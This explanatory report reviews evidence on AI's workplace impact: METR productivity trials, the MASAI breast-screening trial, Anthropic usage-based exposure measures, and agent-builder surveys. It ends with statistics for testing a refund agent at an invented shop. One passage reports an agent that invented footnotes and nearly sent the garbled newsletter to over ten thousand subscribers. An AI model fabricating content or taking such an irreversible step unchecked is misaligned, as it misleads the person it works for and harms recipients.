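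Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On these averages, if a task takes an hour without AI, developers would predict that it would take 46 minutes with AI, actually spend 71, and afterwards believe they had spent 48.

A developer does each task only once, with AI or without, so never sees how long the other way would have taken. Employees who tell their manager how much time a tool saves have the same problem. The manager can't correct their estimates by subtracting a fixed amount, because people may misjudge a newer tool by more or less than these developers did, or may err in the other direction.

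The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, because METR's estimate of the time horizon rose more than sixfold between o3, a model from the spring of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026).

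Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial. Their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that the true gain was probably larger and that the trial could not measure it.

The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably led more to decline. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

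Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and that AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the rest. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time, but researchers will find no saving if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back the tasks they expected AI to shorten most, the average speed-up across all their work would be higher than 6%.

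Time also became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. The hours between starting and finishing a task no longer showed how much work it had taken them. Some said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

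METR's newest design lets every participant use AI. Its pilot from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

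This measures the gain from replacing one model with another, which is useful to a company that already uses AI. It doesn't measure how much either model saves compared with working unaided. The figure also comes from a single task on which a computer can measure progress directly, and people may gain less from the newer model on work that is harder to judge.

### A trial of the whole workflow

Breast cancer screening is a useful comparison from outside language models. The MASAI trial in Sweden, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, tested software that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high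 risk, all with the software's help.

Researchers used an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women to check whether this was safe. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group, or about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so they read roughly one mammogram in eight twice.

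The full results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, but the difference was not statistically significant.

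Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, a difference of 1.4. Combined with the detection percentages, these rates imply that only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group. Most of the extra cancers found in that group would therefore have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. The panel still considers finding them a benefit, because most were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

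MASAI tested the arrangement that hospitals would use, including the reduction in human reading, before they adopted it widely. If the researchers had given both radiologists the software, they might have found more cancers, but they would not have learned whether one radiologist was enough for most women. Similarly, if the kitchen shop plans to let an agent send refunds without a supervisor's approval, it won't learn how that works from a trial in which supervisors approve every refund.

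Tests on past cases do not replace trials at work. Google's mammography software detected more cancers than the first radiologist had on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. But when researchers ran it alongside normal care at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging a mammogram because the new data differed from the old, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

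Cancer screening is easier to study than most office work because radiologists make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and many of the cancers they miss are found later. In customer support or consulting, a bad decision may never be noticed, so even a large trial can undercount errors.

### One researcher's own tasks

People who can't organise a trial can still give an agent some of their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho did this with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

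The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing. The second task was to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's draft left out some of the survey questions and explained one result with claims it did not justify. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. This fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and he concluded he would rather start again.

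The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. Its cursor then hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers, so the agent needed supervision.

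A test like this can reveal obstacles that a benchmark leaves out, such as a newsletter editor that doesn't accept footnotes from Google Docs. The standard is also realistic, because the person who would have to use the work judges it. Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, yet he expected AI to be able to build the website first. He gave it even odds of doing so by late 2027, of publishing an article by mid-2028, and of writing one by around the end of 2028.

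But three tasks can't establish a success rate. An agent that succeeds at half of such tasks would still fail all three about one time in eight. Ho also deliberately chose tasks he expected to be hard, and he knew he was judging AI. He used the tools as he normally would, so a more practised user might have got further. He tested whether AI could do the tasks almost alone, not whether it could save him time if he did part of the work.

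Epoch's larger test in October fixed some of these problems. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but did worse when they had to design experiments or interpret results. This agrees with Ho's experience, but the test still measured what models can do alone and did not compare working times.

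### Newer models and staffing

New models appear every few months, while trials take much longer. Alibaba's trial of the AI agent ended in August 2024, but the paper is from May 2026. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging those found between screenings.

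Estimates of time saved therefore go out of date faster than findings about how people work with a system. A better agent than the one Alibaba tested in 2024 would need help less often, but a worker who took over late would probably still face an annoyed customer.

The trials also measured time, quality and workload, not how many people an employer needs. Saving time on one task can move the delay to another part of the workflow. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Like Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, they compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, so their result depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

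After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code. The number of software issues they resolved did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A trial that measured only how fast developers write code would have missed this extra work, because it fell to their colleagues.

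Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. They can rule out coding agents having reduced these firms' total employment by more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a decline of more than 13.8%, so a firm with a hundred engineers could have cut ten of their jobs because of coding agents without contradicting it.

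## Usage records: does measured capability predict adoption?

A trial covers one company or occupation for a few months, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations from many occupations. To see whether people use AI for the work it can do, researchers match these records to O\*NET's list of tasks and compare usage with an estimate of AI's ability at each task. No benchmark covers every task, so most studies use ratings instead.

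### Scoring exposure

An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scoring rule comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task's score, called β, is 1 if a model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built on top of it, and 0 otherwise. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, and later studies often use GPT-4's ratings. An occupation's exposure score is the average β of its tasks, usually with more weight on those that take more time.

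Suppose a support job at the kitchen shop consists of four tasks. The figures are invented, and the last two columns are for a second measure, which adds records of actual use.

| Task | Share of time | β | Use of Claude for this task | Usage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written queries | 40% | 1 | Frequent, 60% automated | 0.8 |
| Issuing refunds | 25% | 0.5 | Fewer than 100 records | 0 |
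| Settling disputes by phone | 20% | 0 | Frequent, for advice | 0 |
| Inspecting returned goods | 15% | 0 | None | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | 0.525 | | 0.32 |

A model can help with written queries by itself, but for refunds it needs a connection to the order system, so refunds count half. The job's exposure is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525. If AI halved the time for both tasks, the employee would save 32.5% of the working day and might still do part of each task, so an exposure of 0.525 doesn't mean that AI could do 52.5% of the job.

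The weight of 0.5 is a convention. Eloundou and colleagues also published a version that ignores tasks needing extra software, which would give this job an exposure of 0.40, and one that counts them in full, which would give 0.65.

### From feasible tasks to observed use

Observed exposure, Anthropic's measure, combines these ratings with records of how people use Claude. The records come from work-related conversations in the Claude app and from the API, the interface through which companies connect their own software to the model. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula for a task's usage score r:

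r = U × F × A

U is 1 if Anthropic has at least 100 work-related records of the task, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if β is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A is an automation weight that runs from 0.5, if people always do the task together with Claude, to 1, if they hand it over completely. An occupation's observed exposure is the time-weighted average of r over its tasks.

In the example, 60% of the use for written queries is automated, so A is 0.8 if the weight rises evenly with the automated share. Refunds score 0 because there are too few records. Disputes by phone also score 0, even if thousands of employees ask Claude how to calm an angry customer, because the task is marked infeasible in the 2023 ratings. The job's observed exposure is 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32.

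The threshold of 100 records is about 0.0025% of the traffic. A task can pass it even if very few of the people who do that task use Claude, so an observed exposure of 75% doesn't mean AI does three quarters of the work.

Anthropic also compared the ratings with all the Claude use it had observed across four reports, and found that 97% of that use fell on tasks rated feasible, including 68% on tasks with a β of 1. According to Mouchel and colleagues, GPT-4's 2023 ratings give a β of 1 to only 13.5% of tasks and 0.5 to another 41.4%. If people had used Claude equally for all tasks, about 55% of the use would have fallen on feasible ones, so capability seems close to necessary for use.

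Measured capability is far from sufficient for adoption. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of work is rated feasible, but Claude's coverage is 33%. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which can give as little as half weight to use in which a person works with Claude. If all use were of this kind and counted half, 33% coverage would mean that people used Claude for tasks taking up 66% of working time. That would still leave a large gap, though people may do some of the remaining work with other companies' models.

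Most feasible tasks across the economy have too little recorded use to pass Anthropic's threshold. Mouchel and colleagues examined a sample of 1,863 feasible tasks, and only 257 (14%) passed.

The ratings also hardly predict which feasible tasks people use Claude for. If we pick at random one feasible task with recorded use and one without, the task with recorded use has the higher rating 54.3% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tasks with a β of 1 still make up a large share of use because a few very common tasks, such as fixing software errors, account for much of the traffic.

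Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into databases, have 67%. In all three occupations, much of the work involves receiving and producing text, code or records. Many people also do similar work, so a company that builds software around the model can spread the cost over many cases. Anthropic increasingly sees the main tasks of customer service in API traffic, which suggests that companies are building such software. About 30% of workers are in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders.

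### Automated use, collaborative use and success

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on these usage records. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then classified them. Use counts as automation if someone gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little discussion, or if the person only supplies feedback as needed. It counts as augmentation if the person is learning something, working on a task jointly with Claude, or asking for comments on their own work.

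| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related use | 46% | 74% |
| Automated use | 45% | About 75% |
| Time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time a person needs with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tasks Claude completed successfully | 67% | 49% |

Claude also estimated the times and judged the success rates, so both estimates have the weaknesses of any LLM judge. For example, Claude can't tell from a conversation whether the code failed the next day.

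The automated share of chat use rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features for creating files and customising workflows may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

Success is lower in the API, where automation is most common. This may be partly because chat users can correct a misunderstanding and try again. Anthropic's data may also understate API success. Each API record contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so the classifier may see only part of a task that ended well.

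A company can still gain from automation that fails about half the time. If a task takes 102 minutes by hand and 5 minutes with Claude, including the check, and 51% of attempts fail and are redone by hand, the average time by the formula for expected time is 5 + 0.51 × 102 = 57 minutes. This assumes that the check catches every failure.

Claude's success rate in the API falls from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those that would take more than five hours, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, it falls more slowly, and the fitted line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. These figures resemble METR's time horizons, but METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas Claude's users choose what to ask. If users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the records overstate how well the model would do on a random sample of their work. If they give a better model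 harder tasks, its success rate may not rise.

Anthropic also calculates an "effective AI coverage", which weights each task by Claude's success rate and by how much of the job's time the task takes. This weighting changes how occupations rank. People use Claude for only two of a data entry keyer's nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. People use Claude for half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not for the laboratory research that takes the most time.

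The June report compares how people use different products. When people write a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single user prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides by itself, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of this difference to people delegating more of the same tasks. Among sessions that used the Sonnet model, the difference was still 0.26 points, so the choice of model doesn't explain most of it. The product may encourage delegation, but people who like to delegate may also choose Claude Code.

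Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Across occupations, their answers rose with both the 2023 ratings and observed exposure, and on average were higher than observed exposure but lower than the ratings. The respondents were regular users of one product, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared to 4% of US workers. They probably know more than most people about what Claude can do, but their jobs are unusually suited to it.

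### Benchmark scores and use

Exposure ratings are opinions about what AI can do. Several researchers have tried to replace them with measured performance.

*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) links progress on benchmarks for language, reasoning and images to 52 human abilities, and those abilities to occupations. Gulati proposes the resulting index, BAIOE, as a way to forecast where automation pressure will emerge. The index is based on benchmark results and O\*NET's descriptions of work, so researchers would have to compare it with usage records to find out whether people use AI more in occupations with high scores.

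*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) matches the descriptions of 383 benchmarks to O\*NET's definitions of abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge. Each ability, skill or kind of knowledge is given the average score of its matching benchmarks, and an occupation's exposure depends on these scores and on how important each item is in its work. Mathematicians are the most exposed, followed by statisticians and university mathematics teachers. This ranking is quite different from the order in Claude's usage records and probably reflects how many benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning.

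Cantarella and colleagues compared their index with changes in what jobs require, and did not test it against use either. They found that more exposed occupations came to need a narrower range of capabilities between 2011 and 2025. Most of that period came before the models whose scores they used, so AI's progress on these benchmarks can't have caused much of the change.

*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) tested four language models on 263 written tasks covering O\*NET's 35 skills, then checked whether the models scored higher on the skills that matter most in occupations with high observed exposure. The correlation was −0.20, which is not statistically significant with only 35 skills. The models scored highest on mathematics and programming and lowest on active listening and reading comprehension, two skills that matter a great deal in occupations where people use Claude.

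This is weak evidence that capability and use are unrelated. The scoring method rewards long, structured answers, so the models averaged 61.0 on hard tasks but 53.2 on easy ones. A correct but short answer to a reading question may therefore have scored badly. The models, which include Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also out of date.

Jadhav and Danve also report that 78.7% of interactions with Claude are augmentation. They include interactions in which a person gives feedback on Claude's output, whereas Anthropic counts these as automation. Under Anthropic's definition, the automated share in Jadhav and Danve's data would be 53.8% instead of 21.3%.

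Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, measured both capability and use on the O\*NET list of work tasks. To measure use, they matched tasks to 789,768 work-related ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. To measure capability, they had the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 attempt almost 5,000 simulated workplace scenarios in nine occupations. Kimi made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly, and it usually followed the right sequence of steps even when it got details wrong. The share of scenarios it could complete was higher than the share whose tasks appeared regularly in the conversations, so capability was ahead of adoption.

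The size of this difference is uncertain. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and played the parts of the user and the software, which may have made the scenarios easier than real work. Some of the conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5, so the study partly compares a recent model's performance with how people used an older one. Somerstep and colleagues chose the nine occupations partly because people often used ChatGPT for their tasks. To test whether better performance goes with more use, they would have needed to include occupations in which people rarely use it.

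Another index scores tasks by what AI could learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. This is easiest when software can simulate the task and check the result. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had a language model judge this for 17,951 tasks. The 43.9% of tasks that require a physical body score 0. The rest receive a rating from 1 to 10 on each of eight features, such as whether the result is easy to verify, whether software can imitate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. If S is the average rating, the task's score is

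100 × (S − 1) / 9

so an average rating of 7.75 gives a score of 75.

Data entry keyers have the highest score, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high even though β is low for them, because their work has clear outcomes and instruments give immediate feedback. Musicians and chief executives score low even though β is high for them. Across all occupations, the index correlates with β at 0.91, but this falls to 0.38 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical tasks. The two measures therefore agree mainly that physical work has low exposure. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their index with adoption. Data entry keyers also rank near the top in Claude's usage records, but one occupation is not enough to show whether the index predicts adoption.

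None of these five indices provides good evidence that benchmark performance predicts use. Even with better usage data, the answer may depend on the benchmark. In WildChat, legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field. This fits the MIT ratings, where law came last, but not APEX-Agents, where law scores were relatively high.

### One platform's users

Claude's users differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical tasks account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use, although these occupations employ 3.4% of US workers. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Prices, new products and contracts with large companies affect who uses a platform, so a measure based on its records can change even if the work and the models' abilities stay the same.

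Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure measure, using the same ratings of AI's ability in each and changing only the source of the usage data. The estimated relationship with employment varied by a factor of 1.9 across the versions. The estimate based on Claude's consumer data had the opposite sign from the one based on enterprise data.

They then adjusted each occupation's score for how over- or under-represented the occupation was on the platform. This reduced the estimated relationship by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. If a government distributed $10 billion for retraining according to the unadjusted scores, 39% of the money would go to occupations that do not count as exposed under the adjusted scores.

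Yin and Ogut's measure multiplies the ratings by an occupation's share of conversations. Anthropic's formula depends only on whether each task has at least 100 records, so programmers' score doesn't keep rising just because there are many of them. But it still favours occupations with many Claude users, because their tasks reach 100 records more easily.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in adoption. Programmers may be over-represented because Claude is especially popular with them, or because they use every kind of AI more than other workers do. Only the second would be a real difference in adoption, and records from one company can't separate the two. Yin and Ogut conclude that platform data are informative about what active users do with AI, but much less so about people who don't use it or whose work it has already replaced.

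### Ratings that come from a model's beliefs

The feasibility ratings have a different weakness. GPT-4 gave them in 2023 from short task descriptions, without evidence of what AI systems had done. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that such ratings mostly reflect what a model absorbed in training. In one of the paper's tests, changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed the rating of more than 20% of tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico, cited by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, had three newer models apply the 2023 rule. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

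Mouchel and colleagues then gave their models news articles, research abstracts and information about working conditions. With this evidence, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of the ratings, and the correlation with observed Claude use rose by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model.

But stable ratings aren't necessarily accurate. In a later paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the same researchers tested seven models with and without such evidence and reached a more cautious conclusion. The evidence brought the scores of whole occupations closer to observed exposure, mainly by lowering them. It did not make the models better at separating tasks with recorded use from tasks without it, though even without the evidence they did this somewhat better than GPT-4's old ratings.

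### Counting exposed workers

Policy reports often state how many workers are in highly exposed occupations. This number depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5, according to Mouchel and colleagues. The new ratings are the average of the ratings from seven models that had the additional evidence.

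| Weight for tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The support job at the kitchen shop shows why the numbers change so much. With a weight of 0.25, its exposure is about 0.46, so none of its workers count as exposed. Increasing the weight to 0.5 raises the job's exposure to 0.525, so all of them count.

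The new ratings classify more workers as exposed than the old ones do when the weights are low, and fewer when the weights are high. The new rule assumes an agent that can use a browser and office software, so most of the seven models rated more tasks as feasible without anything extra. But they were much less likely than GPT-4 to rate a task as feasible with software that nobody has built yet.

The right weight depends on what the number is for, so more evidence about AI can't settle it. Someone planning retraining for the next ten years has reason to count software that companies may soon build, while someone describing this year's workplaces does not.

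The estimates for individual occupations are also unstable. In a version of the new ratings that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit Claude use, court reporters' exposure fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals' exposure rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

### Findings that survive the objections

The difference between physical and digital work appears in every kind of data. Users of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot all concentrate on work with information. Mouchel and colleagues found the same difference in the ratings when they compared them with a separate classification of physical and non-physical tasks. If one task of each type is picked at random, GPT-4's 2023 ratings give the non-physical task the higher score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half, and the new ratings do so 87% to 92% of the time.

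Ratings also predict which occupations use AI more. Across 756 occupations, the 2023 ratings have a correlation of 0.64 with observed exposure. Some correlation is inevitable because Anthropic uses those ratings as a filter when it calculates observed exposure. But the new ratings, which are not used in the filter, correlate about as strongly, whatever weight is given to tasks that need extra software. Much of the correlation may come from separating office work from manual work, because the ratings are poor at predicting which feasible tasks people use Claude for.

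The gap between capability and use also appears in both Claude's records and the public ChatGPT conversations, but estimates of its size differ. In an early report, Anthropic found that in 4% of occupations, people used Claude for at least three quarters of the tasks. Somerstep and colleagues put the figure for ChatGPT at 0.4%, but they used a smaller, older set of conversations and a different threshold.

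The claim that capability is close to necessary needs a qualification, because people also use AI for some tasks that score 0. Under the new ratings, these make up 12% of the tasks with enough recorded use to count, or 24% after the adjustment to Claude use. Most of them include some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. A model that writes up a technician's inspection report may save ten minutes of a three-hour job, which is far less than half the time but enough reason to use it.

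## Interviews and surveys: how organisations decide

Usage records show which tasks people give to a model, but not what their employers tested first, why they approved one use and rejected another, or what they abandoned, so researchers have to ask the employers. The answers have their own bias, because people who built or bought a system have reason to speak well of it.

### What teams measure before deployment

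Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked how teams build and test agents that have real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, whose agents do work such as obtaining insurance approvals, helping with human resources requests and diagnosing faults in online services. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

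Fifteen of the 20 teams used no benchmark, not even one of their own. They relied on monitoring, users' feedback and A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to different users and compare the results. Of the other five, one wrote a test from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

Every survey question was optional, so far fewer than 86 people answered some of them.

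| Question | Number answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team compare the agent with existing software or people? | Probably 31 | 39% did; 26% said no meaningful comparison existed |
| How does the team check outputs? (several answers allowed) | 31 | 74% have people check, 52% use an LLM judge, 42% use fixed rules |
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | 60 | At most ten in 68% of systems, fewer than five in 47% |
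| What is the biggest challenge? | 29 | 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability |

The first number is inferred from the percentages, which fit 12 and 8 people out of 31. With so few answers, the results are imprecise. Even if the 31 people were a random sample of all agent builders, 74% would be compatible with a true share from about 57% to 86%. The sample was also not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and at events for agent builders.

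The low share of comparisons matters because saving time was a common reason for building an agent. Among 66 people who gave their reasons, 80% named higher productivity and 72% named fewer hours of human work. A team that never measures how long the work took before can't calculate how much time the agent saves. Interviewed teams explained that a clean comparison was difficult because the agent often replaced a mixture of people, old software and documents. Some also reported that the agent took minutes to do work that used to take more than ten times as long, and a rough estimate may be enough for a gain that large.

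Frequent human checks partly make up for the lack of testing, because stopping an agent after ten steps lets someone correct its work before errors compound. Pan and colleagues found that teams set such limits deliberately, and that 16 of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of steps in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

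These answers are about agents built on models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and teams may allow newer agents to take more steps. They also cover only systems that reached users. A team that tested its agent thoroughly and then abandoned it would not appear among the 86, so the figures could understate how much testing organisations do.

Testing also seems to be informal at many companies that sell AI products. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 such companies. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task, seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and seventeen had little confidence that updating the underlying model improved it.

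That uncertainty arises because a team writes its instructions, scaffold and tests around the behaviour of one model, and a new model can break them even if it is more capable. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep older models running alongside newer ones for this reason.

### A typical in-house test

Pan and colleagues found that the teams that did build tests took a similar approach, in fields as different as human resources and cloud infrastructure. The teams wrote a first set of questions with agreed answers, collected real interactions, and had experts review those interactions to extend the set. The kitchen shop could adapt this method to decide whether an agent should handle refunds.

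The first step would be to collect real cases. A random sample of closed refunds from several months is better than a supervisor's selection, because supervisors remember unusual disputes and may leave out the routine ones that make up most of the work. The sample should include cases with blurred photographs or missing order numbers, but exclude anything the employee learned only after deciding, such as a complaint from the customer.

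Next, experts have to agree on the answers. Two supervisors would decide every case separately and then discuss the ones where they differ. If they disagree on 15 of 100 cases, no agent can match both on more than 85, and its score would depend on whose answers the shop used. Some disagreements will reveal unwritten rules, like the exception for kettles with cracked lids. The shop can add these rules to the agent's instructions. It should also record the cases that remain in dispute, since a person will probably have to keep deciding those.

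Then the shop runs the candidate models on the same cases, in the scaffold it plans to use. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed tried the most powerful models available and chose based on the results on their own work. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models, and they considered the running cost negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. A shop that pays its support staff much less may need to take that cost into account. It should also score its employees' original decisions against the supervisors' answers, because an agent that gets 93% right is a poor choice if employees get 98% right but a good one if they get 88%.

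The fourth step is to decide which outputs a person will see. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, the judge gave each output a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because LLM judges can rate outputs too highly. If the shop's supervisors saw only the low-confidence outputs, they would never discover the errors the judge had missed.

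Finally, the shop widens the agent's use gradually. Many of the interviewed teams first gave their agent to colleagues, who could correct its mistakes and were less affected by them. Six teams let the agent read records but not change them. The shop might have the agent draft decisions for a month, then let it issue refunds under $20, and raise the limit only if the supervisors' checks keep finding no problems.

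### What a hundred cases can establish

Suppose the agent gets 95 of 100 cases right. Its true success rate, over all the refunds of this kind it will ever handle, could be higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 100, it runs from about 89% to 98%. At the lower end the agent would get eleven refunds in a hundred wrong, and at the upper end only two.

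In the invented refund example from the start of this account, the agent had to be right 95% of the time for the shop to break even on staff time, so a score of 95 out of 100 doesn't show whether the agent would save time. A larger test might show this. If the agent got 485 of 500 cases right, the confidence interval would run from 95.1% to 98.2%, with its lower end just above the break-even point.

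Detecting rare, serious errors takes even more cases. If the agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, its chance of handling n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A shop that finds no serious errors in 300 cases can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n cases without a serious error rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the shop would need about 3,000 such cases, which is more refunds than a team of twenty may want to regrade.

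The amount of testing an employer needs depends on what an error costs. In an earlier example, a task lost money if AI raised the rate of $2,000 errors by more than 1.25 percentage points, and about 240 cases without such an error would rule that out. If each error cost $200,000, the task would lose money after an increase of more than 0.0125 percentage points, and the employer would need 24,000 error-free cases.

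Both calculations assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they miss half of the serious ones, 300 apparently clean cases are consistent with a serious error rate of up to about 2%. The calculations also assume that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Three hundred refunds for the same faulty kettle are closer to one case than to 300 independent ones, and a sample from March won't contain the disputes that follow Christmas.

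Differences between models are harder to establish than they look. Suppose one model fails five of the hundred cases and another fails nine, including three of the same ones. The models then differ on eight cases, two that only the first failed and six that only the second failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time, so the shop might reasonably choose the cheaper one.

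Choosing the best of several models adds another distortion. If six models each have a true success rate of 90% and make their mistakes independently, the highest score on a hundred cases will average about 94% by luck. The shop can correct for this by retesting the winner on cases left out of the first test.

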